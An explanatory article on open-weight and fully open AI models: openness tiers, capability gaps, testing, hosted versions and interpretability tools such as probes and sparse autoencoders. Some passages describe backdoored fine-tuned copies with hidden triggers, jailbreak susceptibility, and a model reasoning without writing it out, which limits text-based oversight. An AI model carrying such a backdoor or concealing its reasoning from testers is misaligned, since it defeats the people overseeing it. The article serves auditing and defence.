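# Open-source and open-weight AI models: what they let organisations inspect and change, and what stays hidden

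## What is released when an AI model is called open

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine what a model outputs for a given input. Anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and the code needed to run it, and use it without going through the developer. A few developers publish fully open models, which also come with all or most of their training data and the code used to train them. With a closed model, outsiders can only send text to a service run by the developer or a partner and read the output. According to the OECD article *AI openness*, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

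People use "open" loosely for both open-weight and fully open models. An organisation choosing a model needs to know which parts it will get, because what it can check about the model's behaviour and what it can change depend on them.

### The parts of a language model

A language model produces text one piece at a time. A tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The architecture code then combines these numbers with the weights through layers of multiplications and additions. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces a score for every token on the list. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

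The weights start out as random numbers. During pretraining, the first large stage, the developer runs vast amounts of general text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds, using sample conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose answers a program can check. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from some point in training. The training pipeline is the code, settings and procedures that turn data into weights.

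Someone who has only the architecture code can work out how many layers the model has, how they connect and roughly how much text it can take in at once, but not whether the model gives sound medical advice. If they also have the tokenizer, they can get some idea of which languages the developer had in mind, because text in a neglected language breaks into many more tokens.

The weights, together with the architecture code and the tokenizer, are enough to run the model, query it without limit, record its activations and train it further. They contain everything the model learned, but an engineer cannot read them the way a programmer reads source code. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of the security of fully open models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour.

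Organisations can use the training data to check whether a particular document, company or political claim was included and how often it appeared, but the data do not show what the model retained. Zingg and colleagues point out that even a complete dataset can be partly opaque, because developers often generate some of their data with another model, which may be closed. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and those pages can change or disappear.

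A reader can learn from the pipeline what the developer filtered out of the data and which answers post-training rewarded. There is no agreement on how much of it a developer has to publish. Zingg and colleagues set the minimum at documentation plus the code for data processing, training, post-training, evaluation and serving, and treat intermediate checkpoints and training logs as extras. These extras can matter a good deal, though. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put new information into the training data of Olmo, a fully open model, and watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, not just the final weights.

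### Two models with the same code

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to help its buyers choose suppliers. Someone copies the model and fine-tunes the copy, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The dataset contains a few thousand purchasing questions, and every sample answer favours the same supplier. The original model weighs price and delivery times, but the fine-tuned copy leans towards that supplier. Comparing the code would not reveal this difference, because the two models share the same architecture code, tokenizer and settings.

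Only the weight files differ. Comparing them would show that many of the numbers had changed by small amounts, but no single number represents the supplier. A company that had downloaded only the altered copy would have nothing to compare it with.

Developers often change models in this way for ordinary reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's current flagship as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 that was post-trained using much more computing power. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

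The number of weights also makes them hard to read. A small model with 7 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 GB, and reading one weight per second without sleeping would take about 220 years. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56 TB download, or little more than half a byte per weight. Files this compact depend on quantisation, which means storing weights at lower numerical precision so that a model needs less memory. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, comes in several precisions, and the *Ergo* entry on the listing site TrustList gives sizes from 2.22 TB (2 bytes per weight) down to 626 GB.

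So the company has to study the model's behaviour by other means. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. For example, the company could put a thousand purchasing questions to the model and count the recommendations, which it could also do with a closed model. White-box methods also use the weights or activations, so they normally require an open-weight model. Counting recommendations would expose the biased copy if somebody thought to ask about suppliers. But it could easily fail if the person who altered the model had planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a certain reference code on a purchase order, a tester who never typed the code would find no bias.

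### From closed to fully open

Zingg and colleagues sort current models by whether the developer publishes the weights, the data and the pipeline. They place OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 at the closed end. Developers of the best-known downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 family, publish the weights but not the data or the full pipeline.

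The leading open-weight releases of late 2026 are newer than most of the examples in that list. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main download site for models, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open-weight models, including Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral.

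A few developers release the weights along with either the data or the pipeline, but not both. Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data, while the American company Zyphra published the weights and data of its Zamba2 but not the pipeline. Zingg and colleagues found no notable case of a developer that opened its data or pipeline but withheld the weights.

Their fully open group includes OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2; Apertus 1.5, from Switzerland; and Marin, which a Stanford research centre develops with an open community. They use "fully" a little loosely, because the group also includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Nvidia held back some of that model's training data because it had no right to redistribute them.

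### The Open Source AI Definition and the G7 tiers

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An AI system qualifies if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. Permission is of little use to someone who lacks the parts, so the definition also lists what a developer has to supply:

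- the parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's definition does not always require developers to release their data, a concession that some critics reject. According to the organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data that the law lets anyone copy and pass on. They must say where to get data that are public on the web or sold by a third party. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while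 Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. These were trials of the definition, and the organisation does not certify models.

A pass-or-fail test of this kind leaves most downloadable models without a label. The digital ministers of the G7 group of large economies instead treat openness as a spectrum in their non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which they approved in Paris on 29 May 2026 after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative. They ask anyone who calls a model open to state which components are available and on what terms. The document's four tiers all require the weights and the code for running them to be free of charge, but differ in their other requirements.

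| G7 tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | All | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | All, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; a detailed description then takes its place | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricted, for example by commercial use, country or purpose |

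In everyday use, "open-weight" covers both of the lower tiers, which differ only in their legal terms. A licence may forbid a company to resell a model, but the company can still inspect the files just as closely as it could under a licence without restrictions. The step up to Open Source AI matters more to someone who wants to understand a model's behaviour, because it adds the training code and the data, or at least a full account of the data.

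Developers' own labels do not always match the tiers. Amazon describes Ergo as "fully open-weights", but according to the German site KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the model has Amazon's own licence, which attaches conditions to some uses and is not an open-source licence. Those terms would put Ergo in the Weights Available tier. Kimi K3 belongs there too, because, as the blog Interconnected reports, any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell the model as a cloud service.

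Almost no leading models reach the upper tiers. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applied the tiers to the 40 models in its survey that were not closed. Half were Weights Available, half were Open Weights, and none reached either kind of Open Source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of sixteen notable releases included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

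### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An organisation that insists on having the weights gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by taking an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag behind private models may be longer, since companies may have had models at these levels before they released any.

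Other estimates are similar to three to six months, but the lag varies by task. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

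In Amazon's launch figures for Ergo, the ranking of models depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that Kimi and Ergo had caught up, but on a test of scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. On a private test that Amazon built from tasks in its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon has an interest in ranking Ergo above Kimi, but less of one in showing Ergo 20 points behind Opus.

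These figures are all for open-weight models. Choosing a fully open model probably means giving up more capability. RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of its survey because it did not consider them particularly competitive with the models it tracks.

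## Testing a model on one's own machines

An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on hardware it controls, where no supplier can change the model, add text to the prompt or hold back part of the output. It can use the same tests it would give a closed model, such as the thousand purchasing questions in the earlier example, but it knows much better what the results apply to. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with testing closed models: the model can change without notice, testers cannot separate it from the product around it, and the developer withholds information that some tests need. The paper was written for scientists, but a company or public authority that tests a model before relying on it faces the same problems.

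### Models that change without notice

A test result stays useful only while the same model is running. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Nobody can repeat that comparison in full, because OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5.

Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the Grok chatbot on X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two incidents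 and a bad update for the third.

Downloaded weights stay the same until the company using them replaces the file. If someone complains about one of the purchasing assistant's answers a year later, the company can put the same question to the same model. Michaelov and colleagues advise users to keep their own copy and note where and when they downloaded it, since developers can update or withdraw open-weight models too.

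A closed provider could offer something close to this if it let customers choose an exact version, kept old versions running for a reasonable time, and gave customers grounds to trust that it had done both. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a version number in a menu doesn't prove which model is running.

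### The model and the product around it

A commercial chatbot's answer may depend on a system prompt, a web search, a filter that blocks some replies, or a second model. If the chatbot adds up a column of figures correctly, a tester cannot tell whether the language model did the arithmetic or passed it to a calculator.

The same weights can also produce quite different text depending on the rule a program uses to pick tokens. Most programs pick at random, favouring tokens with higher scores, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a lower-scoring token. At temperature zero the program always picks the top-scoring token. Closed providers do not generally disclose which rule they use.

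With the weights, a company can run the language model alone and then add the other parts one at a time. If a purchasing assistant does not favour any one supplier until the company adds its own system prompt, the prompt is the likely cause.

A fair comparison between models also has to account for system prompts and any other components around the language model. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the operators of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots could not verify whether a closed model's answer came from the language model alone. At first, they also ran their open-weight models without system prompts, while the closed models typically came with one. This may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage, and one of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

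Closed providers could host the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers switch off and replace the other parts of the product. How much an organisation needs this access depends on its plans. If it plans to use the finished product, it can test that, and the results will be informative until the product changes. But if the product refuses a reasonable request, the organisation will not know whether the model or a filter caused the refusal, or how to fix it.

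### Output probabilities as a measure of confidence

Closed services often return only text, although the model has calculated a score for every token on its list. The program turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints into three categories, and the model must answer with one word. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it has only three tokens to choose from.

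| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| delivery | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| quality | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

At temperature zero the program prints "billing". It would print the same word if the probability of "billing" were 0.98, so someone who saw only the text could not tell a near-certain answer from a doubtful one.

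A model may well assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer, so the company has to check the probabilities against known answers before using them as a measure of confidence. It could run the model on 1,000 old complaints that its staff have already sorted, then group the results by the probability of the top category. The model might be right 97% of the time when that probability is above 0.9, but only 70% of the time when it is between 0.6 and 0.7. The company could then let the model handle complaints where the probability is above 0.9 and send the rest to a person. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final word also depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the company should run each complaint several times.

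If a company takes the easier route of asking the model how sure it is, a reply of "90%" is more generated text, and nothing in the calculation ties it to the 0.66 in the table. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities, so its stated confidence has no guaranteed relationship to them. They base this on how the models work and did not measure how far apart the two numbers are in practice. The stated percentages might still predict accuracy on the company's 1,000 complaints, but the company would have to test this, and test it again whenever it reworded the question.

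Probabilities can also reveal preferences that never appear in the text. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater instead. The tester checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, even if neither is its first choice. The purchasing company could compare the names of two suppliers in the same way. If the altered copy gave the favoured supplier a probability of 0.66 and the original gave it 0.60, running the prompt once through each model would reveal the difference. With text alone, the company would need about a thousand answers from each model to have a good chance of noticing it.

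Some commercial services do return a few probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to more than 60 providers. They found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach (each endpoint is one provider's service for one model) returned the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and every available model from xAI. That would be enough to sort complaints, but not to compare "leaves" with "water" if either fell outside the top 20. A closed provider could allow this comparison by returning the probability of any token the customer names. Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that had done so since the early models GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. Open weights give the full list of probabilities for every token, as well as the activations, which the white-box methods in the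 next section use.

### Which aims each kind of access supports

Michaelov and colleagues set out how far closed and open-weight models can support different research aims.

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the provider deals with unannounced changes | Yes |
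| Compare models | Only in principle, if testers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The first two rows cover much practical work. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof and a computer checks it, nobody needs to know which version of the model wrote it. Similarly, one dangerous answer is enough to show that a product can give dangerous answers.

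Michaelov and colleagues also advise researchers not to choose a closed model on reported performance alone. This seems too strict for a business. Closed models perform much better on some tasks, and a company that needs the work done may reasonably accept less certainty about why the model performs well. It would still need to repeat its tests regularly.

The "Yes" entries for open-weight models are slightly too favourable. If the questions in a public test were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a company cannot tell this from the weights alone. It can reduce the risk by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

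### How much a clean test result proves

An organisation can run only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, even if it has the weights. Suppose a company runs 3,000 randomly chosen past requests and finds no harmful answers. If the model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate for such requests is no higher than about 0.1%.

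If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the result still allows a failure rate of about one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million tests, all without a failure. A company can run that many on its own machines without paying a provider for each request, but a person or another program still has to judge the answers.

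The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the 3,000 requests were short questions in English, the company cannot apply it to long contracts in Polish. The test is even weaker evidence of how the model will behave when an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, or when an input contains a backdoor trigger that the test did not include.

### The same weights on different software

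To run a model, an organisation needs an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and does the calculation. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether the choice of engine matters by running five open-weight models on five popular engines and a reference program. They kept the hardware, numerical precision and prompts the same and set the temperature to zero.

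The biggest gap was on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A small model derived from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% with the reference program but 61.9% with the engine Ollama, and the two gave different answers to more than 360 of the problems. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its refusals, also varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine.

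Engines round numbers and carry out calculations slightly differently, so the scores they give each token differ a little. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. Pape and colleagues traced other differences to engines' default settings, which users can correct. The 16.6-point gap was the worst case in their main experiment, and on the same mathematics test three of the other four engines came within 0.3 points of the reference. An organisation can avoid most of the problem by testing with the engine and settings it will use in production, and by recording both.

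### Hosted versions of open-weight models

Many organisations do not want to run a large model themselves, so they pay for access to an open-weight model that another company, called a host, runs on its own machines. This brings back some of the uncertainty of closed models. *API-TAIL* (October 2026), a paper on detecting substitutions, explains that a host can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and that no single response would reveal this. Honest hosts also differ in their temperature settings, system prompts and repetition penalties, which makes substitutions harder to detect. When rival tests had to tolerate the same legitimate differences, they had no power to detect, from 200 requests, a host that swapped the model in 10% of cases.

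The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing regular comparisons in August. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives each host's version the same tests of tool use, hard exam questions and recall from long documents. The results differed a good deal by model:

- For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, some hosted versions scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference.
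- For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, the hosts with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference or less on the exam questions, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosted versions matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

A low output limit or a fault in handling tool requests can cause these gaps even if the host has not altered the weights.

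Using a hosted model also makes results harder to repeat. For *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open-weight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which spread the requests over 33 hosts. Even at temperature zero, the share of sentences that received the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts rather than from switching between them. When the researchers ran the same task on their own hardware, the labels were identical every time.

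An unreliable host can undermine a published finding. In 2025 the researcher Arun Jose reported that DeepSeek R1 often reasoned in text that people could not follow. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with another host. The average illegibility score, graded by another model, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of very illegible answers (a score of 7 or more) fell from 20% to zero. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%, which suggests that the first host had set the model up badly. Both hosts apparently used the same 8-bit precision, so checking the advertised precision would not have caught the problem. Jose accepted that the original setup had contaminated the results and that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims.

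Hosts also change their versions over time. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and checked whether the probabilities had shifted. They detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so this does not show that closed models are more stable. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had already found, in *Model Equality Testing*, that 11 of 31 hosted versions of four Llama models behaved differently from the weights Meta had published.

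Paying a host more does not reliably get a higher-precision version of a model. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your ...* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the most expensive host of Llama 3.3 70B on OpenRouter served it at 8-bit precision, while a cheaper one offered the original 16-bit version. The post recommends always choosing a named host. This removes variation between hosts, but the chosen host can still change its setup.

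A customer can do better by briefly running the published weights on rented machines, recording the results and comparing the host's answers with them. After that, it can watch for changes with the hourly check that uses the letter "x", which would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For services that return only text, the 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model shifts how often each one appears. Customers of a closed model can use both methods to detect a change, but they have no published weights to run for comparison.

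### The hardware a large model needs

Running the leading open-weight models takes expensive equipment. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the reference copy of Kimi K3 runs on eight Nvidia B300 data-centre processors, and Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on sixteen GB200s, which are also made for data centres.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token (104 billion of 2.8 trillion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page). This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different weights and the machine has to keep all of them in memory. Split across eight processors, the 1.56 TB download takes up 195 GB on each, plus memory for activations. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many weights, but its files are almost as large (1.51 TB, according to Willison) because they use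 about 2 bytes per weight.

An organisation could save memory by quantising the model further. It would then have to test the quantised copy, because results for the original might not apply to it.

Running large models also takes skilled staff. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent checks of developers' claims among the benefits of open weights, but acknowledges that serving the largest models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and has an interest in promoting open-weight models, which makes its admission that the largest ones are hard to run somewhat more credible.

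Organisations with less money can start with a smaller model. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to begin with small open models and validate them on the task at hand. Some of these models run on a laptop or a university's computing cluster, so the data need not leave the organisation. For a narrow job such as sorting complaints into three categories, a small model may be good enough, and the organisation can check by testing it on the 1,000 complaints that staff have already sorted.

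## Reading a model's internal computations

Testing a purchasing assistant with a thousand questions might reveal that it favours one supplier, but not which part of the model's calculation causes this. With the weights, an organisation can look for the cause in the model's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have developed several white-box methods for doing this.

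The need to read a model's internal computations may be growing. Testers often rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tester who reads only the text of such a model will probably miss more of its reasoning.

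### Recording activations

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, calculates something from it and adds the result to it. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each token's list separately.

An engineer can record activations by adding a few lines of code that copy this list at a chosen layer while the model runs. If the list has 4,000 numbers, a prompt of 200 tokens yields 800,000 numbers from that one layer. Nobody can interpret these numbers directly, so engineers use the other methods to try to make sense of them.

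### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that checks activations for one property, such as whether the user is asking for something harmful. To build one, an engineer collects prompts with and without the property, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A program then finds a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* for which this formula gives a high probability for the prompts that have the property and a low one for the rest:

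*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the recorded activation, and *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If *x* is (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), *w* is (0.4, 1.5, 0.2) and *b* is −1, then *w*·*x* is 3.0, the exponent is −2, and the probe outputs a probability of 0.88.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to detect harmful requests at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and including harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. After training on about 4,000 prompts, the probes were nearly perfect, even on 3,850 prompts from other datasets that used new jailbreaks and disguises. A probe adds almost no computation to running the model, so a company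 could leave one on permanently. Other researchers have tried using probes as lie detectors.

A probe detects only the property it was trained to find, and it can learn a shortcut instead. In the DeepMind data, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team removed these differences. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when writing the answer.

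### Splitting activations into features

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for properties that nobody has named in advance. The method assumes that a model builds each activation by adding together a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature, is a fixed list of numbers the same length as the activation, and ideally stands for one concept. The SAE is trained to estimate both the set of directions and which of them are present in a given activation.

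An SAE is a small separate network that its makers train on recorded activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the version that Google DeepMind used for its open-weight Gemma 3 models. It has an encoding step, a reconstruction step and a training loss:

*f* = JumpReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₀

In the first formula, the encoder *E* and the constants *b* turn the activation *x* into one number per feature. JumpReLU keeps each number above a threshold and sets the others to zero, so most entries in *f* are zero. In the second formula, the SAE multiplies each direction in the decoder *D* by its feature's value, then adds the results and the constants *c* to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

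The loss *L* is the quantity that training tries to make small. Its first part is the squared difference between the activation and the reconstruction. The second part is the number of non-zero features multiplied by *λ*, a penalty that the makers choose. (For most of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain count with a penalty for straying from a target number of features.)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *x* = (3.16, 3.88), and the SAE has three features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the constants are zero, and every threshold is 4.

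| Feature | Direction | Encoder result | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3.16 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3.88 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3.16 + 0.8 × 3.88 = 5.00 | 5.00 |

Only feature C remains, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). It differs from the activation by 0.16 and −0.12, which gives a squared error of 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. With *λ* at 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. Features A and B together could reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty for using two features would make the loss 0.2, so training favours C.

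If the makers had set *λ* to 0.01, C would have a loss of 0.05 and the pair would have a loss of 0.02, so training would favour A and B. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on how its makers configured it as well as on the model.

The features come without names, but a researcher can guess what one represents by reading the passages where its value is highest. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), shows one that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. There are far too many features for people to label, so McDougall and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions. They tested each description by asking the model to pick out, from a shuffled set of passages, the ones in which the feature was active. Frequently active features scored slightly worse than rarely active ones.

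### Tracing a calculation across layers

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It therefore replaces the block's calculation with a sparse set of features.

This makes it fairly easy to measure how one feature affects another. If the researcher holds the model's attention fixed, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is the earlier feature's value multiplied by the match between its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder. For example, if the value is 2 and the match is 0.75, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later one's encoder result. A program can start at the token the model produced, work backwards through these links and draw an attribution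 graph of the features that contributed most. McDougall and colleagues drew such graphs for a prompt that begins "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the abbreviation.

They also trained two more elaborate kinds:

- A skip transcoder has an extra direct path from input to output, which handles the simple part of the block's calculation and leaves the features for the rest. This improved accuracy.
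- A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature at one layer contribute to the outputs of later layers too. If a model spreads a concept over several layers, the graph can then show it once instead of repeating it.

On the abbreviation prompt, the cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the answer. But they take a lot of computing power, because the number of weights they need grows with the square of the number of layers. DeepMind released them only for its two smallest models.

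An attribution graph describes the transcoders' imitation of the model. If the imitation is poor on a particular prompt, the graph may show a computation that the model did not perform.

### Testing causes by removing or adding a signal

The article *J-Space* lists three things that should support any claim to have found a model's internal representation of a concept: a way to identify and interpret the representation, evidence that the model uses it in different contexts, and evidence that it has a causal role and doesn't merely accompany the answer.

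Researchers test whether a feature affects the model's answer by changing the activation while the model is running. One way is ablation, which removes the feature's signal. In the example above, an engineer could ablate feature C by subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation, leaving (0.16, −0.12) for the later layers to use. If C seemed to represent a favoured supplier and the assistant stopped recommending that supplier after the ablation, the company would have evidence that C contributed to the preference. If the recommendation stayed the same, C might be irrelevant, or the model might also hold the same information elsewhere.

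To steer a model, an engineer adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation and checks whether the output moves towards the concept the feature represents. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations of Meta's Llama 3 8B, labelled the features automatically and steered the model's output by adjusting them, while trying to limit the loss of quality.

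Steering can also be used to change a model without training it. It is limited as evidence about causes, because a strong enough push along a direction can produce an effect even if the model rarely uses that direction. Ablation on ordinary prompts is a better guide to what the model normally does.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the cost of building tools

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind published on 19 December 2025, is probably the largest set of such tools released for an open-weight model family. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion weights.

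| Tool | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SAEs | Three points in every layer of all ten models |
| Transcoders, with and without the skip path | Every layer of all ten models |
| Crosscoders, which are SAEs that treat several layers together | Four layers at each of the five sizes |
| Cross-layer transcoders | The 270-million and 1-billion sizes only |

For every layer, users can choose a dictionary of about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries of about a million. The licence lets anyone reuse the files, including commercially. Google DeepMind (2024) released an earlier set for Gemma 2, with more than 400 SAEs and 30 million features, many of which probably overlapped.

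Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, roughly 70,000 times the size of the Kimi K3 download. It also trained over 1 trillion weights, more than ten times as many as the ten Gemma models combined. Few organisations that use a model could afford to do the same.

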